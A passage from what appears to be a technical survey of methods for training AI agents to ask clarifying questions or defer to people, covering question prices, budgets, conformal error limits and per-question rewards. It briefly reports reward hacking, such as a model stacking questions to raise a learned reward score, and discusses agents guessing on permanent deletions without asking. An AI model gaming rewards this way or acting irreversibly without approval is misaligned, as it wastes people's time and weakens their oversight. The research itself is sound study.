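The break-even price can vary widely, judging by accuracies from the same paper's supervised experiments. When the answer was missing from its database, the bot was right less than 1% of the time without asking and 88.5% of the time after asking, so asking would raise its expected reward at any price below about 1.75. When the question was misspelled, a bot trained to answer directly was right 75.4% of the time and one trained to ask for a paraphrase was right 88.9% of the time, so the break-even price would be only 0.27.

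A price adapts to how much an answer helps, but not to how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an agent handles 100 permanent deletions, where it is 90% sure what the company wants, and 100 deletions with a backup, where it is 70% sure. As before, a question takes 5 units of a person's time, and a mistake costs 100 units without a backup and 10 with one. Suppose also that an answer removes all doubt. The total expected cost then depends on λ, the price in training:

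| Price λ | Permanent deletions | Deletions with a backup | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Asks: 500 | Asks: 500 | 1,000 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | Acts: 1,000 | Asks: 500 | 1,500 |
| Above 0.3 | Acts: 1,000 | Acts: 300 | 1,300 |
| Best behaviour | Asks: 500 | Acts: 300 | 800 |

No single price gives the best behaviour. A price between 0.1 and 0.3 is the worst choice, because the agent asks for help when a mistake would do little harm and acts alone when it would do a lot. To reach 800, the developer has to penalise a failed permanent deletion more heavily or use a different price for each kind of task.

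How often an agent asks at a given price also depends on who answers. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trained a model to ask questions while solving math problems. With the same rewards, replacing the simulated user with a stronger model raised the average number of turns from 1.80 to 2.27 and accuracy from 32.7% to 34.0%. An agent trained with a well-informed simulated user may therefore ask real people more often than their answers justify. When rewarded for efficiency alone, the model took the fewest turns, but its accuracy was only 25.1%.

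### Charging only for success

If questions also lower the score of a failed attempt, an agent that expects to fail can score higher by not asking. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*. They trained small reasoning models to query stronger models when they lacked knowledge. A correct attempt earned 1 minus a penalty for the computing it used, including the queries, and a wrong one earned 0 however many queries it made.

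If a query adds an amount m to that charge and there are no other costs, it pays when

p₁(1 − m) > p₀.

If m = 0.3, a query that raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.14 (0.2 × 0.7). A query that raises the chance from 0.8 to 1 reduces the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.7. Deducting 0.3 for every query, whether or not the agent succeeds, would make both queries reduce the expected reward. Applying the penalty only after success therefore shifts questions towards tasks that the agent will probably fail. This suits queries to another model but is less suitable for questions to people, who spend time answering even if the agent then fails.

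### A fixed number of questions

A budget is easier to explain to a user than a price. For example, the agent may ask two questions and must then continue without asking more. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated household robot with budgets of different sizes. The robot received a request such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It could ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. For each task, K was the smallest number of questions needed to identify the right object.

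Among policies trained separately with budgets of K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4 questions, those with larger budgets had higher success rates but also asked more questions relative to the minimum. With the default budget of K, the robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in unfamiliar homes and 65.2% of tasks with new kinds of ambiguity. A version that couldn't ask questions succeeded in 33.7% and 22.4%, about as well as picking an object at random.

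Yet the robot with the default budget asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions in unfamiliar homes. It could exceed its budget of K questions and lose only 0.05 of reward for each extra one. Success was worth 10, so an extra question increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by a little over half a percentage point, counting the small penalty for each step.

The experiment also relied on knowing K, which the simulator could supply because it had the location of every object. Nobody knows K for an ordinary request. The agent has to guess at the remaining gaps if the budget is too small, and can fill the budget with questions of little value if it is too large.

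A developer can penalise unhelpful questions separately. *IntentRL* (2026) trained a model to question users before a research task and penalised questions that repeated earlier ones, strayed from the subject or merely restated the request.

Fixing the number of questions can still work better than leaving it to the model. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removed a known number of details from requests and trained models to recover them. One test based the number of questions on how many details were missing, while another let the trained models stop at any point. In the second test, the models got answers to between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer questions on average, depending on the model and the simulated user, and recovered less of the missing information. Training had made their questions much more useful but hadn't taught them when to stop asking.

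### How a budget becomes a price

A budget can also apply to the average over many tasks, which lets an agent save its questions for the tasks that need them. Suppose a developer wants the highest success rate with at most B questions per task on average. A standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

success rate − λ × (average questions − B).

Since B is a constant, this is the same as subtracting λ for each question. The developer raises λ if the agent asks more than B questions per task on average, and lowers it if the agent asks fewer. For example, if the budget is 0.5 questions per task and the agent asks 0.8, raising λ by a tenth of the excess would increase it by 0.03. At the λ that just meets the budget, one more question per task would raise the success rate by roughly λ.

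*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) applies this reading of the price to a cheap model that can consult a stronger one. Its controller, ARIA, can call the adviser before each step, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result. It decides based on how far the task has got, whether the last output contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. It learns the value of consulting in each situation from the task's eventual success or failure, minus a fixed price per consultation.

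On 50 software tasks, with three runs of each, the price had a large effect:

| Setting | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| λ = 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |
| λ = 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| λ = 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |

(Here λ is scaled so that it is roughly the price of consulting at every opportunity, measured in solved tasks.)

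The consultations removed first as the price rose seem to have been more useful than those removed later, the reverse of what a rising price should do. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.35 removed 0.75 consultations per task and lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.50 removed another 0.48 and lowered the success rate by less than 5 points. A developer who used the λ = 0.10 controller on a random 56% of tasks, and no adviser on the rest, would average 1.55 consultations per task, the same as at λ = 0.50, but could expect to solve about 35% of tasks instead of 29.3%.

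The higher prices may look worse than they are, because Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the values from runs they had collected at λ = 0.10 rather than training new controllers for those prices. With so few tasks, chance could also explain part of the pattern.

A budget alone doesn't determine when the agent asks. When it consulted at random moments, the agent averaged 2.53 consultations per task and solved 28.0% of the tasks, while ARIA averaged 2.78 and solved 48.0%. An agent that consulted at every opportunity until it had used its four permitted calls solved 34.0%. ARIA sometimes ignored relevant advice, which was the main cause of 58% of its remaining failures on these tasks.

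### Limiting how often the agent is wrong

For some work, the most natural requirement is a maximum failure rate, such as wrong deletions in at most 10% of cases, however many questions that takes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for meeting such a limit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next actions and scores each one. The planner rules out actions with low scores, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

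The cut-off comes from past tasks where the right action is known. For the customer records, suppose the company has 99 past requests whose correct meaning it now knows, and wants a failure rate of at most 10%. The model scores the possible meanings of each request, and the company uses the tenth lowest of the 99 scores given to the correct meanings as the cut-off. If new requests resemble the old ones, the correct meaning of a new request will score at or above the cut-off at least 90% of the time.

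With a cut-off of 0.15, if the model gives the three meanings of "old" scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all three remain and the agent asks. If the scores are 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, only one remains and the agent acts. When the correct meaning remains, the agent either acts on it or gets it from the person, so it fails at most 10% of the time, provided the person chooses correctly.

The method doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate probabilities. A model with poor scores can still meet the error limit, but it will have to ask about nearly everything, because the cut-off will be too low to rule out many options. The error limit therefore doesn't control how often people are asked. It can also force questions that aren't worth asking. For example, if there is a backup, an agent that is 90% sure should act, but a 2% error limit might make it ask.

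The 10% limit is also an average over all requests. If 80% of deletions have a backup and the agent gets 2.5% of them wrong, it could get 40% of the permanent ones wrong and still meet the limit. A company that cares more about permanent deletions needs a separate limit for them, with its own set of past requests. An agent with a 10% chance of error at each of 20 independent steps would complete all of them correctly only 12% of the time, so for tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets its cut-off using whole sequences of actions.

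### Telling the model the price

One way around the limits of a single penalty for asking is to state the penalty in the prompt and train the model to respond to it. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions with more than one meaning, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model could guess, answer for several meanings at once, or ask which one the user meant. Its reward was the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus penalties for asking and for each word of the answer.

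They sampled many conversations with a simulated user at different prices. For each question and pair of prices, they found the course of action with the best average score across all the question's possible meanings, and trained the model on the best examples of that course of action. Averaging stopped a single lucky guess from becoming a training example.

The table shows how often each model asked a clarifying question at three prices:

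| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price of a question rose, while the later Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, so newer models may need less training to follow a price. The trained model adjusted smoothly to prices it hadn't seen in training.

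The trained model followed the price better on average than on individual questions. When raising the price from 0 to 20 changed whether it should ask, it made the right change only 45% of the time, and 62% of the time on a second set of questions about financial documents. It also asked for clarification on 26% of the unambiguous questions in the first set, compared with 40% of the ambiguous ones.

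A prompt can also state an error limit. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a target in the prompt. They started from the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, in which a wrong answer loses more points as the target rises. An earlier attempt to train one model on many targets had failed; the model behaved almost the same at every target.

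He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which cancels the effect of the penalty's size in groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. In those groups, a target of 0.9 has the same effect as a target of 0.1. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. The researchers instead subtracted the group's average without dividing by the spread. High targets then produced penalties large enough to dominate training, so the researchers also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training.

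With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Unlike the cut-off in conformal prediction, a target in a prompt comes with no guarantee. The model missed the target by the most on obscure factual questions that it could rarely answer.

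GRPO's division should distort a price on questions in the same way. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass, but four asked a question first. Those four get a reward of 1 − λ, and the other four get 1. After the division, their advantages are −1 and +1, whether λ is 0.01 or 0.5. On tasks that the agent always completes, a tiny price therefore discourages questions as strongly as a large one. The size of the price affects the advantages only in groups with at least three different rewards. These effects follow from the formula, but He and colleagues tested only abstention. Lee and colleagues also left the division out when they trained models to pay for queries.

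### Different prices for different questions

Some questions ask more of a person than others. Sun and colleagues set their penalties by the effort of answering, while Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, set theirs by how much the answer reveals. Their simulated robot has to find one particular object, such as a certain laptop, in a building that contains others like it. It can ask four kinds of question, with weights that come from an analysis of how people give directions:

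| Kind of question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Is this the object? | 0.103 |
| Which room or area is it in? | 0.162 |
| What does it look like? | 0.182 |
| Which way should I go? | 0.240 |

A successful search scores 1 if the robot asks no questions. Each question multiplies the score by e⁻ʷ, where w is the question's weight. Asking for directions reduces the score by about 21%, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by a factor of at least 1.27. A rise from 0.2 to 0.26 is enough, but a robot with a 0.8 chance of success should never ask for directions, because even a rise to 1 is only a factor of 1.25.

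Zhao and colleagues put these weights in the prompt, along with the number of questions left, rather than training the robots on them. One existing agent, GTA, went from 8.25 questions per search to 3.44, while its success rate barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.0%, so many of its earlier questions evidently didn't help. Another agent, COIN, went from 9.06 questions to 2.61, but its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. COIN stopped asking for directions altogether, and those may have been the questions it needed most. Because the prompts gave both the weights and the remaining budget, it is hard to tell which caused the changes.

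GTA asked 86% fewer questions about appearance but only 58% fewer about the route, although route questions carried the highest penalty weight. This could be sensible if the agent could usually recognise the object without help.

Information-based weights are useful for measuring how well a robot can manage alone. They are less suitable for deciding when to interrupt someone, because they penalise the most informative answers most heavily, even those a person could give in a second. For example, a records manager may be able to say "use the seven-year limit" immediately, but that answer would carry a heavy penalty because it settles everything.

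### Several questions in one message

A penalty for each message gives an agent a reason to put several questions into one. Suppose λ is 0.1 per message and three questions would each raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points. Sending any one of them alone would lower the expected reward, but sending all three in one message would raise it, because together they add 12 points. The agent can also add useless questions to a message without increasing the penalty.

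No study appears to have shown that a price on questions causes agents to bundle them. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which trained a model to write replies that a learned reward model scored highly. The model learned to stack questions, among other habits that raised its score, both in single replies and in longer conversations. The paper describes no price on questions, so agents can learn to bundle them without one. If an agent trained with a price starts to bundle questions, a developer would need to compare it with an agent trained without one before attributing the bundling to the price.

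Lee and colleagues saw something closer to the opposite. Their examples taught the model to make one query per problem, but after reinforcement learning it made repeated queries that each used little compute. The penalty depended on how much compute the queries used, so combining several questions into one query would have reduced it only slightly.

Bundling questions can save a person time. If each interruption takes 3 units of time and each question takes 1 more, three questions take 12 units in separate messages and 6 in a single message. A penalty for each message plus a smaller one for each question would encourage the agent to combine useful questions and leave out the rest. HiL-Bench resolves at most one blocker per question, so an agent trained on similar tasks would learn to ask separately even when a person would prefer a single message.

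Another option is to penalise messages that go over a word budget, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did. But length is a poor guide to how long a question takes to answer. "Which of these records does the law require us to keep?" is eleven words, and it could take the records manager all afternoon to answer.

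## Rewarding the questions that change the outcome

Penalties for asking, limits on the number of questions and limits on errors control how many questions an agent asks, but do little to teach it which ones to ask. To teach that, training has to reward the questions that helped. Researchers have tried rewarding a question when it asks about information known to be missing, when the reply makes the right answer more likely, or when the reply changes what the agent does next. All three approaches have improved small models in tests with simulated users. The most direct measures of a question's usefulness need information that is rarely available in ordinary work, such as a list of everything missing from the instructions.

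### One score for the whole attempt

An agent's question brings a reward only later, when the reply improves the rest of the work. But GRPO gives every question in an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the records task. It asks what "old" means in four attempts and about the log file's format in four. Two attempts contain both questions and two contain neither. The agent always passes if it knows what "old" means and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so six attempts pass. Each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The question about "old" gets +0.58 every time. The log-file question gets +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, which averages zero, as it should for a question that makes no difference.

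Over enough attempts, GRPO can separate the useful question from the useless one, but it does so slowly because luck has a large effect on any group of eight. If the agent always asks both questions together, GRPO can't separate them. Both get the same credit, so training reinforces the useless one too.

Good questions also get negative advantages when the agent makes an unrelated mistake, for example if it learns what "old" means but then gets the deletion command wrong. The model learns nothing from groups whose attempts all score the same, and these are common at the start of training. *InfoPO* reports that they made up 31% to 42% of groups on two benchmarks, and 76% to 81% on τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks. An agent that never asks is even harder to correct, because none of its attempts contains a question that training could reinforce.

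Zhang, Knox and Choi tested next-turn preference labels, which avoid part of this problem because they depend on the answer the user ends up with. The effort ratings in PPP don't avoid it, because they measure how much work a question causes, whether or not the reply helps.

### A test with shopping questions

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a test where they could calculate how many questions each request needs. A shopper refers to an item, for example by asking how highly rated "that one" is. The agent gets a list of the items the shopper could mean, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions in the shop. At each turn it either names an item or asks about one attribute, and a script replies truthfully. It can ask up to three questions, and each one subtracts 0.1 from its score. A correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, so a question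 is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. Of the 2,483 test cases, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two, and the other 48 need at least three or can't be resolved.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, did badly without training. It asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, below the 79.2% it reached when the prompt told it to answer immediately. The 51.9% figure overstates how often it sought clarification, because the scoring counted any reply that ended with a question mark. On a smaller development set, 234 of its 368 opening questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the shopper meant.

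Imitation fixed nearly all of this. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the model to copy the decisions of an oracle, a program that knows the right item and always asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates. The trained model asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions in 98% of cases. Deciding whether to ask was easy to learn because clear cases list only one item, and 150 training examples were almost enough. Learning to ask several good questions in a row took far more examples. On cases that need two or more questions, accuracy rose from 33% with 150 examples to 71% with about 11,000 and 88% with nearly 30,000.

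They then tried to improve on the imitation model with reinforcement learning, running each method five times:

| Method | Average reward | Right number of questions when two were needed | Right number on the 48 hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

GRPO's lower average reward comes mostly from one run. After about 8,000 training cases, that run stopped asking a second question, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Its reward was 0.881, so the other four runs must have averaged about 0.937, almost the same as imitation. One run in five is too little evidence to estimate how often GRPO training makes a model stop asking a useful question. On the 48 hardest cases, though, the five runs' scores varied so little that all of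 them must have been below imitation's. On the development set, the averages imply that one GRPO run never asked anything, which Khebour and Krishnaswamy don't explain.

GRPO's formula suggests one way that training could fail to reinforce a useful second question. Suppose two items remain after the first question. In a group of four attempts, three ask again and score 0.8, while the fourth guesses. If the guess is right, it scores 0.9 and gets an advantage of +1.73. If it is wrong, it scores −1.1 and gets −1.73. The two advantages are the same size because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so scoring 0.1 more than asking counts as much as scoring 1.9 less. A guess with even odds therefore gets an average advantage of zero, as though it were as good as asking, although guessing earns −0.1 on average and asking earns 0.8.

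Nobody has tested whether this caused the failed run, and it can't be the whole explanation. ArCHer estimates a separate value for each turn, and its usual error was also answering one question too early. GRPO made at most 66 updates to the model in each run, while BACE made more than 28,000, so the methods differed in much more than how they assigned credit.

BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking) leaves the imitation model unchanged. At each turn, that model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a separate chooser estimates the value of each and picks the one with the higher value. To begin training the chooser, Khebour and Krishnaswamy took 150 training cases, copied the situation at every turn, and played it out once with the question and once with the answer. Comparing the two results directly measures the value of asking at that point. They then trained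 the chooser further with reinforcement learning.

BACE matched imitation, and its five runs agreed on all but 2 of the 2,483 cases. In more than 99% of decisions, the chooser followed the simple rule of asking while more than one item remained. It was given the number of remaining items as an input, so it didn't have to identify the possibilities itself. An agent told to delete "old" records has no list of possible meanings to count.

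### Paying for each gap found

Trinh and colleagues had a list of the gaps, or blockers, in every HiL-Bench task, so they could reward questions directly. Their agent receives +0.3 for a question that targets a new blocker and −0.1 for one that targets no blocker or repeats an earlier successful question. At the end, it also receives a reward from 0 to 1 equal to the share of blockers it found, but nothing for passing the task.

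Let h be the chance that a question hits a new blocker. Leaving the final share aside, the question's expected reward is

0.3h − 0.1(1 − h) = 0.4h − 0.1,

which is above zero when h is more than 25%. The final share makes the reward more generous. In a task with four blockers, each new hit adds another 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 and the threshold falls to 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. An agent can miss five times for every hit and still gain.

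If its questions succeed less often than that, the agent scores higher by never asking, because asking nothing scores 0. To discourage silence, Trinh and colleagues withhold the final share from an agent that finds no blockers, but that agent's share would be zero anyway. A weak model could therefore learn to stop asking before it learned to ask well.

They trained separate versions of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for databases and software, each on 120 tasks, and tested each version on 30 others. Precision and recall rose in both fields, which produced the 28-point gain in Ask-F1 on database tasks. Pass rates also rose, even though passing earned no reward, presumably because these tasks are almost impossible to pass without answers to the model's questions. Each version also improved in the field it wasn't trained on, though by less. With only 30 test tasks, one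 task changes the pass rate by more than three points, so small differences are unreliable.

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. A simpler possibility is that it learned a habit of asking several narrow questions per task, which would also transfer because tasks in both fields contain three to five blockers and use the same ask_human() tool. Testing the model on tasks with complete instructions would help separate the two explanations, because a model with only the habit would keep asking.

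The reward also has no term for harm. Every blocker is worth the same +0.3, whether a wrong guess would misname a file or permanently delete the wrong customers' records.

### Measuring what a reply is worth

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use the right answer to each task instead of a list of gaps. Their method, CIGAsk, calculates how much a reply helps. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The calculation works as follows:

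1. The model asks which period the user means, and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, replies that it is 2019.
2. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the right figure with the reply in the conversation.
3. The same copy calculates it again with the reply removed.
4. The question earns 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, within fixed limits.

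If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. When an untrained model asked for "more context", the user only repeated the request. A reply like that leaves the ratio near 1 and the reward near zero. This reward applies only to the question that produced the reply, unlike the score for the final answer.

It does nothing for a model that never asks. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

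| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request has probability a of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.6a − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3a, so the bonus alone favours asking when a is above one third. If not asking about a clear request also earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half. Scaling all the bonus's rewards and penalties by the same factor does not change the threshold, only how much the bonus counts compared with the score for the answer.

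Removing one or both parts shows what each contributes. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's words match the right answer.

| Training reward, besides the answer score | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
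| Value of the reply and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Value of the reply only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus made the biggest difference to how often the model asked about ambiguous requests. Adding the value of the reply improved the model's answers after it asked a question.

The full version still asked many needless questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly 61% of the conversations in which it asked a question would have started with a clear request. A version built on another model, Gemma 2 9B, asked questions in response to about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, which would lower the 61% to about 17%.

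Each of these results comes from a single run, and the method seems sensitive to its settings. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score by about 9 points out of 100, while removing the value of the reply lowered it by only 5. When the model in training scored its own questions, instead of a frozen copy scoring them, it ended up asking questions on only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell to 0.607.

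The reward also depends on getting correct replies. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model asked questions about 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In a check of eight cases, the 3-billion-parameter model's reply fitted the intended meaning only once. A 7-billion-parameter model's replies fitted in all eight, and training with it worked nearly as well as training with GPT-4o. Real people who misread a question or misremember a policy would presumably weaken the training signal in the same way.

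### Rewarding a change in the next action

InfoPO rewards a question when the reply changes what the agent does next. It doesn't use the right answer to calculate this reward. For example, an agent might ask what "old" means, hear "closed accounts", and write a command that deletes closed accounts. InfoPO calculates the probability of that command given the reply, then replaces the reply with "No information found." and recalculates the probability. The reward is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over the command's tokens. If the agent would have written the same command anyway, the reward is close to zero.

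This gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. The method adds the new reward to the usual outcome advantage, and a gate reduces the new reward's weight when the attempts in a group have different scores. With the settings for two of the three benchmarks, the gate lowers that weight on a pass-or-fail task only from 0.5 to about 0.27, even when the attempts divide evenly between passes and failures. On τ²-Bench, the weight falls almost to zero.

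On a collaborative programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42.6% of tasks after this training, compared with 35.2% for the best competing method. The gains on τ²-Bench were only about one percentage point in each of its three areas. Most of the overall gain depended on rewarding outcomes. Averaged over all the tests, the full method scored 0.455, compared with 0.312 without the outcome reward and 0.267 for the untrained model.

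An agent earns this reward whenever its next action changes, even for the worse, so broad questions might be enough to earn it. *InfoPO* tests for this by comparing broad questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", with questions about a specific detail the task needs, such as an order number. It also includes a version trained without the gate.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
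| Specific questions, share of the top-earning 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions, share of the top-earning 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a specific question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a broad question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per task | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, broad questions earned slightly more on average than specific ones, and conversations grew longer. With the gate, specific questions earned more, even among turns of similar length. Broad questions still earned more than half as much as specific ones, so the gate weakens the incentive to ask them but doesn't remove it. Raising the reward's weight to four times the highest value that worked well made the agent seek so much feedback that its results got significantly worse.

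### Questions that people can answer

An agent can ask for information it needs and still get no help because the person doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) accounts for this in the reward for CLARITI, the question-asking model that raised a coding agent's success rate from 22.4% to 36.8%.

The researchers first had GPT-5 and a smaller model write questions about vague bug reports. GPT-5 then judged a question answerable if the complete version of the report contained the requested information and the vague version didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for things the person reporting the bug could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. Unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal workings.

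CLARITI's reward checks a set of questions in four stages:

1. The vague report doesn't already contain the answers.
2. The questions are specific to this report and don't repeat one another.
3. The complete report contains the answers.
4. The questions concern the kinds of information that most affect success, with error messages weighted highest.

Each stage contributes a quarter of the reward, and a set of questions that fails one stage earns nothing for the later ones. This order prevents a model from scoring well on answerability by asking for facts already in the vague report. The reward doesn't include the coding agent's success, since running the agent for every set would take too much computing.

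CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, which reached 35.6%, but asked 3.0 questions per report instead of 5.1. Only 37% of its questions were answerable, almost the same share as GPT-5's, so its advantage came from asking fewer questions and aiming more of them at errors.

The evidence that the answerability stage itself helps is hard to interpret. Without it, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. A version without the fourth stage got about the same number of answerable questions per report, 0.86, yet solved 32.0%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions, but such a small change in their number seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. The complete report is also only a stand-in for what its writer knew, since the writer could have known more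 or less than it contains.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal. Not asking earns zero. They found that an overly helpful simulated user undermines this reward, because the model can learn the goal by asking a generic question. Their simulated user therefore reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant.

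In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained to step in with questions while another agent handled customer-service tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 15.4% without the model to 17.8% with it, and training cut the model's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The tests covered only 165 tasks, but the drop in questions is large, and it happened even though the reward did not penalize asking.

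### What ordinary work can supply

The methods differ in what a developer must know about each training task:

| Method | What the reward needs | Whether ordinary work supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| BACE | The possible meanings and a score for the answer | Sometimes, as when a customer chooses from a catalogue |
| HiL-Bench's reward | A list of gaps | Rarely; annotators have to write it |
| CIGAsk | The right answer and an ambiguity label | Answers sometimes, labels rarely |
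| InfoPO | The reply and a score for the outcome | Replies often, scores where somebody can check the work |
| CLARITI | A complete version of the request | Sometimes, if later messages fill the gaps |
| Deng and colleagues' reward | A statement of the user's true goal | Sometimes, once the work is finished |

InfoPO appears to need the least annotation, but someone still has to write down the details missing from the request so that its simulated user can answer questions about them, even if the reward never uses those details. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and each attempt may contain a different question that needs its own reply. A log of real work contains a reply only to the question the agent actually asked, and the person who replied won't answer several other versions for training.

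People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections, and a developer could treat some of those interruptions as examples of when the agent should have asked a question. This would work less well for mistakes that nobody noticed. If an agent told to delete old customers guessed what "old" meant, deleted the wrong ones and heard no complaint, the request would seem clear from the log, and training on that log would teach the agent to guess again.

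These rewards also give agents little reason to ask for approval. HiL-Bench's tool would treat "Shall I go ahead?" as irrelevant, and the agent would lose 0.1. Under CIGAsk, the request would earn little because a yes adds no information about the right answer. InfoPO would reward the request only to the extent that the agent would have held back without a yes, so an agent ready to delete the records anyway would earn almost nothing by asking first.

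## Learning to defer: training a model to hand decisions to a person

A model can use records of how well people have decided similar cases to learn when to hand a decision to a person. Machine learning researchers call this learning to defer. They designed it for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and the theory for classifiers is well developed. Research on language models has mostly studied an easier version in which the person is always right, and even there the models judge their own accuracy badly. Long tasks add problems because a mistake at one step affects the next and the person may not be there to take over.

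### A fixed cost for refusing

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow developed the first theory of when a classifier should refuse to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual modern statement. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label, and a fixed amount c, less than 0.5, for a refusal. Chow's rule is to refuse when the most likely label has a probability of 1 − c or less.

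At c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, so it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore train classifiers to determine only which side of the threshold a case falls on, without estimating the probability. Modern neural networks often get such probabilities wrong, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates.

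The fixed penalty for refusing a case also doesn't account for how well the person who receives it will decide. The penalty is the same whether that person will almost certainly get it right or will do worse than the classifier.

### A cost that depends on the person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for deferring with one based on the person's own errors. Their model can choose a label or pass the case to an outside decision-maker. For example, a model that looks for skin cancer might be unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it would refuse those cases, but it should decide them itself if the doctor is even less accurate on them. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

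Let h(x) be the model's label for case x, m the person's label and y the right one. Let r(x) be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the model and the person together as the average of

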